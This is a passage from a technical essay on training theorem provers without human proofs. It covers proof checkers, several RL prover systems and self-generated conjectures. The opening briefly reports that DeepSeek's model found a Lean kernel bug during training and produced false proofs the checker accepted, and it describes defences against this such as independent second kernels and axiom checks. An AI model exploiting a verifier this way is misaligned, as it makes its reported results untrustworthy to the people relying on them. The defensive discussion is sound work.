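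Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone explicitly asked it to. DeepSeek's model is arguably a counterexample, because it found its trick during ordinary training. It needed only a large number of attempts and a reward for success, without any intention to cheat.

### Making the checker harder to fool

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he points out that set theory and the simple type theory behind HOL4 start from very few principles. Users of those systems derive recursive data structures by proof, outside the kernel. Lean's kernel instead has built-in rules for them, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Paulson recommends HOL4, HOL Light or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to people who care most about soundness. His recommendation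 supports Wu and colleagues' choice of environment.

Paulson also doubts the value of a second checker because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. Selsam was looking for mistakes deliberately, but a long training run is much like a deliberate search. The second checker does have to be independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had copied the relevant part of Lean's kernel and had the same bug.

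Checking a proof of ordinary size with a second kernel now takes little effort. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs them all. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could still make con-leche unreliable, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A builder can save more time by rechecking only the proofs that the main kernel accepted, because a wrong rejection only loses a training example.

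Very large proofs are harder to check. Xena reports that an attempt to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says current external kernels cannot handle the billion-line libraries that some Lean users are proposing.

Lean users also recommend tests beyond the kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists four questions from Xena's post: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. Rute says the axiom test would have exposed DeepSeek's false proofs, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. A tool that rechecks finished files would have missed them on its own, because the false theorems were never in the files.

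No kernel can answer the question of whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Artificial Wasteland, a website that supports its mathematical claims with 26 Lean files, applied the four questions to its own work. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

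A builder can also restrict the prover's moves. The Collatz proof depended on code that sent a definition straight to the kernel, and a prover limited to nine tactics cannot do this. De Moura rejects such restrictions as a general defence for Lean, because an attacker could bypass them by writing files directly or altering memory. They make more sense in training, where the builder controls the interface and the prover can only choose from a list of moves.

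A short list of moves doesn't help if the logic is inconsistent. In the version of Peano that Poesia and Goodman describe, the type of all types is itself a type, which leads to a contradiction called Girard's paradox. They judged that this didn't matter for their experiments in school algebra, and noted that they could avoid it as Lean does, with an infinite hierarchy of types. A much stronger prover might find the contradiction. To help detect such a flaw, a builder could have the prover try to prove the negations of statements it has already proved. If the checker ever accepts proofs of both a statement and its negation, either the logic or the checker is faulty.

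## Learning to prove given statements without human proofs

Once a builder has chosen a formal environment, the prover needs statements to practise on. The simplest arrangement is for people to supply the statements but no proofs. The prover then improves by repeating four steps:

1. It searches for a proof of each statement, within a limit on time or moves.
2. The checker accepts or rejects each proof it finds.
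3. Training makes the moves in the accepted proofs more likely.
4. The improved prover tries the statements again, including the ones it failed to prove.

Training can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a proof. Suppose there are 20 legal moves at each step and a proof takes nine moves. A blind search may have to try 20⁹ sequences, or about 500 billion. A trained policy that gives each right move a probability of 0.5 makes all nine with probability 0.5⁹, so it needs 2⁹ = 512 attempts on average. In general, a blind search over b moves to depth n needs about bⁿ attempts, while a policy that gives each right move probability p needs about 1/pⁿ.

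| Probability of each right move | Attempts for a 9-move proof | Attempts for an 18-move proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (random choice among 20) | 500 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| 0.5 | 512 | 262,144 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 614 |

A search doesn't have to start over after every mistake. Levin tree search, a method from *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), examines positions in order of their depth divided by the probability the policy gives the path to them. It is guaranteed to examine no more positions than this ratio for the solution's position, which is roughly 5,000 in the example with p = 0.5. The guarantee helps little with an untrained policy, because the ratio is then enormous.

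The same arithmetic explains how the loop makes progress. With 1,000 attempts per statement, a random player can expect to find proofs of two moves but not three, since 20² is 400 and 20³ is 8,000. At p = 0.5, 1,000 attempts are enough for proofs of about ten moves, and at p = 0.7 for about 19. Training on short proofs therefore lets the player find longer ones, provided that similar moves work in both. If the first round finds no proofs, there is nothing to train on and the player does not improve.

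### Starting from random moves

Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, ran this loop on a large collection of general mathematics. Their system, rlCoP, assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. It builds a tree of statements, and a branch closes when it contains both a statement and its negation. The proof is complete when every branch has closed. At each step, the prover can only extend a branch using one of the given facts or close it against a statement higher up.

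A prover can search forever even on a trivial problem. Suppose the facts are P(0), not-P(0), and the rule that P(x) implies P(x+1). Starting from P(0), the prover can use not-P(0) and finish at once, or it can use the rule to reach P(1), then P(2), and so on without end. Older provers of this kind avoid this by trying all the small trees before any larger ones. Kaliszyk and colleagues removed that safeguard, so rlCoP had to learn which branches to avoid.

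The search is much like AlphaZero's, with 2,000 simulated continuations before the prover commits to each move. The policy learns from how often the search visited each move. The value function learns to predict 1 for positions in a successful search, reduced by 1% for each step still to go, and 0 for positions in a failed one. The zeros are unreliable because every problem in the collection was provable, and a failure only meant that the prover had run out of steps. Kaliszyk and colleagues used XGBoost, a fast method that combines many decision trees, instead of a neural network, and found that it did about as well with hand-designed descriptions of the formulas.

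The 32,524 problems came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. The prover trained on 29,272 of them and was tested on the other 3,252. Each attempt could use up to 200,000 inferences.

| Prover | Test problems proved, out of 3,252 |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 431 |
| Tree search without learning | 804 |
| mlCoP, a conventional prover of the same type | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after one round of training | 1,354 |
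| rlCoP after five rounds | 1,624 |

After five rounds, rlCoP proved 42% more test problems than mlCoP. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because using the learned policy and value function made each inference about four times slower. When mlCoP was allowed 20 times as many inferences, rlCoP's lead was much smaller, with mlCoP solving 43% of the whole collection and rlCoP solving 50% of the test problems.

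Five more rounds brought no improvement, and rlCoP still proved only about half of the training problems, too. The collection also made the task easier, because other automatic provers had already solved every problem in it, and each problem came with its own list of facts, so rlCoP didn't have to search a library for them.

*Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019) replaced hand-designed descriptions of formulas with a neural network that uses only the connections between symbols, not their names. The network guided the same type of prover better. In a separate test, a network of this design correctly guessed 65% of the symbols' names, so a prover without the names still has information about which concepts people have defined.

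### Finding useful theorems in a library

Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, addressed the harder case where the prover must find the relevant facts itself. Their prover works in HOL Light, a proof assistant related to HOL4. At each step, it chooses a tactic and a set of premises, the earlier theorems that the tactic will use. There are only a few tactics but, on average, about 10,000 possible premises. If a step needs one particular theorem, 16 premises picked at random will include it about once in 600 tries.

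An untrained network chooses premises not much better than chance. When Bansal and colleagues let the network choose all the premises, the loop stalled almost immediately. The finished prover proved only 7.0% of 3,225 validation theorems, which it had not trained on.

The remedy came from document search, where a score called tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency) measures how similar two texts are, giving more weight to rare words. Here the texts are formulas and the words are symbols. If n of the library's N theorems contain a symbol, the symbol has weight log(N/n). In a library of 10,000 theorems, a symbol that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, and one that occurs in only ten has a weight of about 6.9. Each formula becomes a list with one number for each symbol, which is the symbol's weight if the formula contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity of two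 formulas is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A goal about orthogonal matrices will therefore tend to bring up theorems that mention orthogonality, rather than theorems that only share an equals sign with it.

During training, the prover combines the premises the network chooses with the theorems most similar to the goal. Many of these premises are irrelevant, so the method depends on tactics still working when given premises they don't need. Bansal and colleagues tested this by adding random premises to steps that were known to work. With 32 extra premises, a rewriting tactic still gave the same result 73% of the time. MESON, a tactic that searches for a proof in first-order logic, succeeded 97% of the time with four extra premises but only 6% of the time with 32.

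After each success, the system removes the premises one at a time and reruns the step, keeping only those whose removal changes the result. The network trains on the remaining premises and learns to rank the discarded ones lower. Without this pruning, it would also learn to select irrelevant premises that it had happened to include in successful steps.

| What the network trained on | Validation theorems proved |
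|---|---|
| Its own proofs, with no suggested premises | 7.0% |
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Its own proofs, with suggested premises | 56.3% |
| Human proofs and its own, with suggested premises | 59.9% |

The prover trained without human proofs beat a network of the same design trained only on human proofs. This shows that practice can replace human proofs, though it required far more computing power. One training run took five days and used over 25 years of processor time, most of it spent searching for proofs, while the other network learned from proofs that already existed.

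Adding human proofs to the training raised the prover's score by 3.6 percentage points, whereas in Go, learning from human games led to a weaker player. One possible reason is that AlphaGo Zero could generate unlimited games, while this prover had only 10,214 training theorems and learned nothing from those it couldn't prove.

Similarity alone does not explain the success either. When tf-idf chose all the premises and the network learned only to pick tactics, the system proved 43% of the validation theorems at some point during training, compared with 64% for the full method. In another run, Bansal and colleagues used tf-idf to find an initial batch of proofs and then let the network alone choose premises. The loop no longer stalled, but it proved fewer theorems than the version that kept exploring.

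Some information from human proofs influenced the design. The researchers chose among three versions of tf-idf by checking which best recovered the premises that people had used. A choice among three options conveys less than two bits, so this hardly matters. The prover probably gets much more information about human proofs from the library, because it may cite any theorem that comes before its goal, including theorems it has never proved. People often state a lemma because they need it for the next theorem, so a list of earlier theorems contains a good part of many human proofs.

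### Learning when to abandon an attempt

The HOL Light prover learns which tactics and premises to use, but it searches in a fixed breadth-first order. TacticZero, by Wu and colleagues, also learns the search order, so it can learn to go back and try something else after a bad tactic, as a person would.

TacticZero keeps a record of all its partial attempts. Each attempt is a list of goals, and proving all of them would complete the proof. A network estimates how easy each goal is, adds up the estimates for each list, and uses the totals to choose which attempt to continue. TacticZero can therefore return to any earlier point in the search. With the same trained tactic choices, it proved 132 of 268 test theorems using the learned search order and 116 using the best fixed order.

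The prover has 50 steps for each theorem. It earns 5 points for a proof, or 15 if it has rarely proved the theorem before, and loses 5 if it fails. Proofs are rare at first, so Wu and colleagues added smaller rewards: 0.2 for closing a subgoal, 0.1 for producing new subgoals, and −0.1 for a step that does neither. A prover that only produced new subgoals for 50 steps would earn about 5 points, which the penalty for failure would cancel. The prover also tends to forget proofs it found by luck. If it fails on a theorem it has proved before, the system has it repeat one of its recent proofs.

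Training took two weeks on a single graphics processor. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran three established automatic provers, E, Vampire and Z3, on the same 268 theorems with a limit of ten seconds each. Even with a learned method for selecting premises, the three together proved 112. TacticZero proved 71 theorems that they missed, and they proved 51 that it missed, so a user would prove the most theorems by running all four.

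Some of TacticZero's proofs are shorter than the human ones. One example is the theorem that if two lists match item by item, they still match after you remove the first n items from each. The human proof splits into cases by whether n exceeds the length of the list, and uses several library theorems about lengths. TacticZero's proof uses only induction on n, induction on the list, and routine simplification. A prover trained to imitate the library's proofs would have had no example of this proof to learn from.

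"From scratch" in the paper's title needs two qualifications. As with the test theorems, Wu and colleagues knew in advance that the nine tactics could prove every training theorem. Before the loop began, they also trained the part of the network that reads formulas to reproduce 4,360 definitions and theorems from HOL4's library. This is pretraining on human mathematics, though on a tiny scale and without any proofs.

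That component turned out to limit the whole system. Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024), in *BAIT*, retrained TacticZero with different networks for reading formulas. In their rerun, the original version proved 90.7% of its training theorems at least once, but only 43.0% of 237 new ones. A graph neural network raised the score on new theorems to 64.6%. But Lamont and colleagues had first trained this network to predict which theorems depend on which others in HOL4's library. Those dependencies come from human proofs, so the higher score doesn't count as a result achieved without them. They also changed the design and the pretraining together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

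### Why HyperTree Proof Search began with human proofs

In all three systems, the prover picks its moves from lists, so even an untrained network will sometimes pick a right one. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, had their network write each step as text instead. They state that a randomly initialized network would never produce a valid step.

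Their example of 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath shows the difficulty. Metamath has no tactics, and its only rule is to substitute expressions into known theorems. The first step cites the theorem that if A = B and C = B, then A = C. A is 2 + 2 and C is 4, which are both in the goal, but B is 2 + (1 + 1), which the prover has to come up with. TacticZero avoids this problem by restricting itself to variables already in the goal, but that rules out any proof that needs a new expression.

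Lample and colleagues therefore gave their network a lot of human help. They pretrained it on about 6 billion tokens from mathematics papers, then trained it on about a million steps from human Metamath proofs. It then began to search for proofs and learn from its successes, while continuing to train on the human proofs.

| Human input | rlCoP | HOL Light prover | TacticZero | HyperTree Proof Search, on Metamath |
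|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 29,272 | 10,214 | About 1,070 | About 36,000 |
| Proofs | None | None | None | About a million steps |
| Library | A list of facts with each problem | HOL Light's | HOL4's | Metamath's |
| Tactics or solvers | None | HOL Light's | Nine from HOL4 | None |
| Pretrained weights | None | None | Only for reading formulas, from 4,360 library statements | From 6 billion tokens of mathematics papers |

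The search is also adapted to proofs. In Go, a player can concentrate on the opponent's most likely reply, but a prover has to prove every subgoal that a step creates. The search therefore estimates a step's chance of success by multiplying the chances for its subgoals. If a step creates two subgoals with chances of 90% and 50%, its own chance is 45%. Each simulation follows all the subgoals together, so any simulation could produce a complete proof.

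The network trained only on human proofs proved 65.4% of 1,000 Metamath validation theorems, with 32 attempts at each. After it had also trained on its own proofs, the figure was 82.6%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second counts every theorem solved at least once during training, which included attempts at the validation statements. On 1,000 test theorems not used in training, the score rose from 61.2% to 72.4%, which is the better estimate of how much the prover's general ability improved. The larger rise on the validation theorems is still relevant to someone who wants proofs of particular theorems and can train the prover on their statements.

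More attempts alone would not have produced this gain. In a smaller experiment, Lample and colleagues gave a frozen network as many attempts as one that kept learning. The frozen network levelled off at 66%, while the other passed 74% after a week and was still improving. Training on only the shortest proof of each theorem, instead of every proof the search found, also raised the validation score from 57.4% to 68.6% with eight attempts per theorem.

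### What became of this work

Newer systems have far surpassed these scores. On miniF2F, a set of competition and undergraduate problems, HyperTree Proof Search proved 41% of the test problems in 2022. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.6% with general-purpose language models.

This loop is still widely used. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), reinforcement learning has become a key way to train language models to prove theorems, often by alternating between searching for proofs and learning from them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes one such system, which drops any statement the model has proved more than three times so that training focuses on harder ones. But these systems start from pretrained language models.

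A smaller group of researchers has continued to work with provers like rlCoP. *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) uses the same kind of Mizar problems and modest equipment, with one experiment taking eight days on a single consumer graphics card. According to the survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024), the strongest conventional provers use a different method called saturation, which keeps deriving consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Similar training also works for these provers. In *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023), a system called ENIGMA gradually improved at arithmetical reasoning by solving harder and harder Mizar problems and learning from its solutions.

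*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a small open system, is the closest recent successor to HyperTree Proof Search. It started from random weights and solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with about a ninetieth of the older system's computing power. Kripner and Straka too considered human examples necessary, because producing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. They first trained the network on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. They consider it an open question whether such small provers could match large language models with the same computing power.

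The supply of statements is another limit. Lample and colleagues concluded that searching for proofs of existing statements would probably not provide enough training data in the long run, and they expected provers to need a way to generate new theorems automatically.

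## Letting the prover set its own problems

rlCoP, TacticZero and the HOL Light prover all learned without human proofs, but people chose the statements they practised on. If people supply no statements either, the system has to produce its own, and most of them should be provable with some effort. A false statement has no proof to learn from, and an obvious one teaches the prover very little.

### Why random statements are poor teachers

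Hobson's plan relies on random grammatical statements. Fournier, Gardy and colleagues (2007), in *Classical and intuitionistic logic are asymptotically identical*, calculated how many such statements are valid in a small part of propositional logic, where formulas contain only variables and arrows. Every formula of this kind amounts to "if A₁, A₂ and so on, then x", where x is a single variable and the premises can be formulas of any size. With k variables to choose from, only about one long formula in k is valid. Most of the valid ones are trivial because x is itself one of the premises, as in "if p, and if q implies r, then p".

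As formulas get longer, the share that are trivial approaches (4k+1)/(2k+1)². Fournier and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the share of formulas that are valid, and it is close to this value when k is large.

| Variables | Trivially valid | All valid formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3% | Between 9.3% and 17.8% |
| 100 | 0.99% | Between 0.99% and 1.14% |

Suppose a prover trains on 1,000 long random formulas with 100 variables. On average, about 989 are invalid, ten are trivial, and at most one or two need a nontrivial proof. Those one or two may be far too hard for a prover that has just started training, and a failed search can't distinguish them from the invalid ones.

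Hobson would let the model disprove statements as well as prove them. This helps in arithmetic, where 2 + 1 = 0 has a short disproof. It helps much less here, because the negation of an invalid formula is usually invalid too. For example, "p implies q" is true for some values of p and q and false for others, so the axioms prove neither it nor its negation.

A generator can avoid false statements by deriving its theorems from the axioms. *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) does this for ten sets of axioms, in subjects such as geometry, group theory and set theory. The generator applies between 5 and 15 random inferences and gives the last formula as the theorem to prove. Every inference after the first must use the previous step's formula, which stops the generator from producing only shallow consequences of the axioms.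 When the generator chose among the possible inferences with equal probability, the formulas tended to grow exponentially, so Firoiu and colleagues made it favour short ones.

The best prover trained on these theorems solved 72% of about 600 human-written problems, while a basic version without learning solved 42%. So training on even crude synthetic theorems can help with human mathematics. The setup did get some indirect human help, though, because Firoiu and colleagues chose the number of steps and the preference for short formulas in each subject to produce the problems that were hardest for E, a conventional prover with many hand-made search rules.

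This generator doesn't improve along with the prover. The best network soon proved nearly all the synthetic theorems in most subjects and had little left to learn from them. The generator also can't produce some forms of statement, such as those that introduce new hypotheses. In principle it could have produced 78% of the human-written problems, but only four of the 30 in number theory.

*Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) trains a theorem generator using a second network that learns to distinguish synthetic theorems from human ones. This gives the generator a standard for what is worth producing, but the standard comes from a collection of human theorems. A system that doesn't use human theorems needs another standard, and the obvious candidate is the prover's own performance.

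### Purgał's proving game

Stanisław Purgał designed a two-player game in which one player constructs a theorem and the other tries to prove it. The system starts with axioms and inference rules but no theorems, proofs or practice problems. *Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic* (Purgał and Kaliszyk, 2022) gives the full rules and reports tests of the game in several logics.

The first player, called the adversary, starts with a blank, X, and constructs a proof of it. Each rule it applies fills in part of X, so X is a theorem once the proof is complete. The table follows an example from the paper but omits one unused assumption. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊥ is a falsehood, from which anything follows.

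| Adversary's move | Still to prove | Theorem so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X | X |
| 1. Assume A, prove C | C, given A | A → C |
| 2. Make C a pair and prove each half | D, given A <br> E, given A | A → (D ∧ E) |
| 3. Get D from D ∧ F | D ∧ F, given A <br> E, given A | A → (D ∧ E) |
| 4. Match D ∧ F with the assumption A | E, given D ∧ F | (D ∧ F) → (D ∧ E) |
| 5. Get E from a falsehood | ⊥, given D ∧ F | (D ∧ F) → (D ∧ E) |
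| 6. Get ⊥ from G ∧ ⊥ | G ∧ ⊥, given D ∧ F | (D ∧ F) → (D ∧ E) |
| 7. Match G ∧ ⊥ with the assumption D ∧ F | Nothing | (D ∧ ⊥) → (D ∧ E) |

The program then locks the remaining letters and passes the theorem to the prover, which wins if it finds a proof and loses otherwise. In this example, the prover won in four moves because it skipped the split into D and E and derived the whole conclusion from the falsehood.

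The adversary loses if it fails to complete its own proof, so every theorem that reaches the prover is provable. It earns its reward when the current prover can't prove the theorem, so the problems should get harder as the prover improves. Self-play gives the prover an opponent of roughly equal strength, which ordinary theorem proving lacks.

One network plays both sides, using a search much like AlphaZero's. AlphaZero values a position by averaging over all the continuations it has tried, so one complete proof among many dead ends would hardly raise the average. Purgał and Kaliszyk changed this rule so that if a player can move to a position where it is certain to win, its current position also counts as a certain win.

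The adversary has already built a proof of the theorem, so when the prover loses, the program adds the adversary's moves to the training data as a demonstration. The prover can therefore learn even in a round where it loses every game.

For comparison, Purgał and Kaliszyk trained another network on theorems from an adversary that moved at random. They were able to use a million random constructions for it, whereas each round of the game used 10,000. Both networks then attempted problems written by people.

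| Test problems | Solved after training on random constructions | Solved after training on the game |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, with tree-shaped proofs like rlCoP's | 73 | 79 |
| First-order logic, in a Hilbert system | 38 | 37 |
| Linear logic, where a proof uses up its assumptions | 37 | 34 |
| S5, a logic of necessity and possibility | 4 | 24 |
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, written as rules of inference | 4 | 10 |

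The game did better in six of the ten settings, worse in three and equally well in one. The comparison slightly favours the game, because its figures come from whichever round of training did best on the test problems. In most of the logics, performance stopped improving after a few rounds. Purgał and Kaliszyk don't know whether computing power like AlphaZero's would have changed this. Their system was also much weaker than conventional provers for first-order logic, whose proofs can involve millions of steps, while its own were limited to about a hundred.

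### When one player wins every game

The game stops being useful for training if either player always wins. Purgał and Kaliszyk tried it with saturation, the method behind the strongest conventional provers, and the prover won every game after the first round. The adversary normally has an advantage because it can change the theorem late in its own proof, as when F became ⊥ in the last move above. Saturation removes this advantage because it requires every expression to be fixed at the start. A randomly playing adversary then almost never constructs a theorem that an untrained prover can't prove, so the prover has almost nothing to learn from.

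They worry more about the opposite failure because it would be stable. A hash function is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. An adversary can pick an input x, compute its hash y, and pose the theorem "some x has hash y". The proof takes one line if you know x and is practically impossible to find if you don't. An adversary that discovered such theorems would win every game and have no incentive to pose anything else. The demonstrations wouldn't help the prover, since knowing the input for one output doesn't help with the next, and the prover would gradually forget what it had learned.

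Purgał and Kaliszyk didn't see this in any of their experiments, and some of their logics may contain no such theorems. A stronger adversary in a richer logic would have more opportunities to find them. Firoiu and colleagues similarly point out that reversing hash functions and factoring large numbers meet the criteria of a generator that aims for short, difficult and varied problems.

One precaution is to reward the conjecturer only for statements the prover manages to prove, so that unprovable statements earn no reward. But early in training the prover can prove hardly anything, so the conjecturer has few rewarded examples to learn from.

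### Turning failed searches into proofs

Hindsight relabeling turns failed proof searches into training data. A search that doesn't reach its goal still derives other formulas, and each of these is a theorem with a known proof. If a player of the stack machine is trying to prove A → A and ends up with D → (A → (B → A)), its moves are a proof of the second formula. Ota and colleagues use this in their system. Whenever its search reaches a theorem, the moves that led there become a training example for proving that theorem.

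Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021), in *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay*, measured how much relabeling contributes by itself. They used 1,116 problems written by people, so the results don't depend on the difficulty of inventing statements. Their prover derives consequences by saturation, and a network scores formulas to choose which to use next. After a search, the program picks one of the derived formulas and treats it as the goal. The formulas that led to it become examples of good choices, and others from the same search become examples of bad ones.

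| Prover | Problems solved, out of 1,116 |
|---|---|
| Basic search, no learning | 490 |
| Learning only from proofs of the given problems | 753 |
| Learning with hindsight relabeling as well | 949 |
| E, with up to one hour per problem | 935 |

The largest gains came where the basic prover was weak. On a set of 143 problems about fields (number systems with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division), the basic prover solved six, the one trained only on successful proofs solved eight, and the one trained with relabeling solved 86. On another set of nine problems, the first two solved none and the one with relabeling solved all nine. Here the training loop had no proofs to start from, and relabeling supplied some.

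Relabeling produces far more data than a network can use. A search that derives n formulas offers n possible goals and roughly n² pairs of a goal and a formula that may have helped to reach it. Most of the formulas are also very long, because there are exponentially more long formulas than short ones. Some that Aygün and colleagues observed had more than 6,000 symbols. A search by contradiction ends with an empty formula, so short ones are probably more relevant to a real proof. The researchers therefore gave formulas of size s a weight of

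1/ln(s + e) − 1/ln(s + e + 1)

where e is about 2.718. The weight falls from about 0.12 at size 1 to 0.00045 at size 100. It falls slowly enough that sizes above 100 still have about a fifth of the total weight, so the network continues to see some long formulas.

### Minimo, step by step

Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, combines relabeling with a conjecturer that learns. It starts with the axioms of a subject and a network with random weights, and it works in Peano, the environment with a finite list of legal steps. The same network generates conjectures, suggests proof steps and estimates how promising a position is.

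The first obstacle is grammar, because a random network that wrote freely would produce strings like "+ = ( 2" and leave the system with no statements to try. Minimo uses constrained decoding, in which software works out which continuations are legal at each point and the network chooses only among those. Types determine what is legal. For example, if the network has chosen to write an equation between numbers, the left side must be a number, so the software might offer 0, a sum, or a variable that the statement has already introduced, but not another equation. If the network chooses a sum, the software requires two more numbers, and so on until no gaps remain.

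With this method, even an untrained network always writes a well-formed statement, but the statement may be false, such as 2 + 1 = 0. Purgał's adversary produces a theorem by proving it, whereas Minimo's conjecturer writes the statement before anyone knows whether it has a proof.

Next, the prover attempts each conjecture with a tree search guided by the network. If it finds a proof, Minimo scores the difficulty of the conjecture by the proof's log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the steps:

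log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

A lower score means a harder conjecture. A proof with four steps of probability 0.5 each scores −2.8, one with nine such steps scores −6.2, and one with four steps of probability 0.1 each scores −9.2. A short proof with unlikely steps can therefore count as harder than a long routine one. A score of −6.2 corresponds to about 500 search attempts, and −9.2 to about 10,000.

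The score also depends on the prover's current ability. A nine-step proof with a probability of 0.2 per step scores −14.5. Once training has raised the probabilities to 0.7, the same proof scores −3.2 and no longer counts as hard. Minimo trains the network on conjectures labelled with their difficulty and then has it generate hard ones, so the standard for a hard conjecture rises as the prover improves. If the search finds no proof, the conjecture doesn't count as hard, however long the search took. This rules out an adversary's strategy of posing impossible problems.

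Relabeling then recovers proofs of other statements from some of the failed searches. Suppose the conjecture is 2 + 1 = 0. The search can't prove it, but it may work out the left side from the two axioms of addition, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. Writing 1 as 0 + 1 gives 2 + 1 = (2 + 0) + 1. Since 2 + 0 = 2, the right side is the number after 2, which is written 3. So the failed search contains a proof of 2 + 1 = 3.

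This example trains the network in two ways. The prover learns which steps establish 2 + 1 = 3, and the conjecturer learns that 2 + 1 = 3 is the kind of statement that can be proved. In Aygün and colleagues' experiment, only the prover could learn, because people had fixed the list of problems.

### What Minimo achieved

Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Each run had five rounds. In each round, the network generated 200 conjectures and the prover attempted them, expanding the search tree up to 1,000 times per conjecture. Each run involved only 1,000 conjectures, not counting relabeled ones.

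The longest proof Minimo found in group theory grew from four steps to nine over the five rounds. Its group axioms include commutativity, so the groups were Abelian, and many identities are easier to prove for Abelian groups.

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on 35 theorems of propositional logic (30 according to an appendix) from a textbook by Stephen Kleene. They also used ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an online game that teaches people to prove basic facts of arithmetic in Lean. Minimo never trained on these statements, but it got better at proving them as it practised on its own conjectures. This is better evidence of progress than the difficulty of those conjectures, because people chose the test theorems without knowing which ones Minimo could easily prove.

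The mathematical results are very modest. Nine steps in Peano is about the length of the shortest solution to x + 1 = 10, and the Natural Number Game begins with exercises for people who have never written a formal proof. Minimo shows that a network can start learning without human statements or proofs, but not how far it could get with a much larger budget.

### Statements that stay easy

Without relabeling, Minimo's conjecturer settled on easy statements, probably because a weak prover only succeeds on easy conjectures, so these are the only provable examples the conjecturer gets. Asking it for "hard" statements helps little when the hardest provable example is still simple. The conjecturer learns to write more easy statements, the prover gets better at proving them, and little in the training pushes either toward harder ones.

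If the conjecturer settles on easy statements, the prover proves a larger share of them, which a careless builder could mistake for success. Poesia and colleagues plot this share for each round. A climb towards 100% is a useful warning sign, but it is ambiguous by itself because a prover that is improving quickly would also prove more. To tell which is happening, a builder can keep a frozen copy of the prover from an early round and use it to score all later proofs. The probabilities it assigns to them will keep falling if the conjectures are getting harder, and stay flat if the conjecturer has settled on easy statements.

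If the share in the same plot instead falls towards zero, the conjecturer is producing statements that are false or too hard for the prover, and the prover is learning almost entirely from relabeled failures.

### Statements that get longer but no deeper

With relabeling, the difficulty scores rose, but partly because Minimo's conjecturer, as Chen and Li describe it, "generates longer and more complicated conjectures rather than deeper conjectures".

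The distinction is easy to see in group theory. Every group has an identity element, e, and multiplying any element by e leaves that element unchanged. The equation e · g = g states this axiom. The equation e · (g⁻¹)² = (g⁻¹)², where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g, looks more advanced but is the same axiom applied to (g⁻¹)². A conjecturer could keep substituting new expressions, such as (g⁻¹)³ and ((g⁻¹)²)⁻¹, indefinitely without needing a new idea.

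The difficulty score handles such statements poorly because it only measures how unlikely the proof was. In Peano, building a large expression can take several steps, and each step lowers the log-likelihood. If the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of three steps that only assemble an expression, they lower the score by 3.6, the same amount as one insightful step with a probability of 0.027. Relabeling may worsen the problem, since it adds whatever long formulas the search happened to reach, and a proof found by accident tends to have a low likelihood. This could explain some of the growth from four steps to nine, so proof length is weak evidence of depth.

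A builder can check for this by replacing each compound expression, such as (g⁻¹)², with a single new variable wherever it occurs, then testing whether the prover can still prove the statement. Here the result is e · x = x, which is an axiom, so the longer version added nothing. If most of a round's hard conjectures reduce to a few short ones, the apparent progress comes mostly from longer notation. Another sign would be difficulty scores that keep rising after performance on an outside test, such as Kleene's theorems, has levelled off.

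Penalizing length, as Firoiu and colleagues did in their generator, removes some of these statements but also deep theorems with long statements. Chen and Li propose rewarding variety instead, and STP, a self-play system built on a pretrained language model, filters out conjectures that look needlessly complicated. Neither approach rewards the conjecturer for choosing one short, varied and difficult theorem over another.

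Firoiu and colleagues suggest judging theorems by their usefulness, since mathematicians care about theorems that help to prove other theorems, and a program can count how often this happens. Nobody would cite e · (g⁻¹)² = (g⁻¹)², for example, because it is a special case of the identity axiom, which they could cite instead. Minimo can't apply this test because its library is fixed, so it can't use a theorem it has proved in later proofs. Ota and colleagues' system and a follow-up to Minimo both remove this restriction.

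## Building up lemmas and definitions from the axioms

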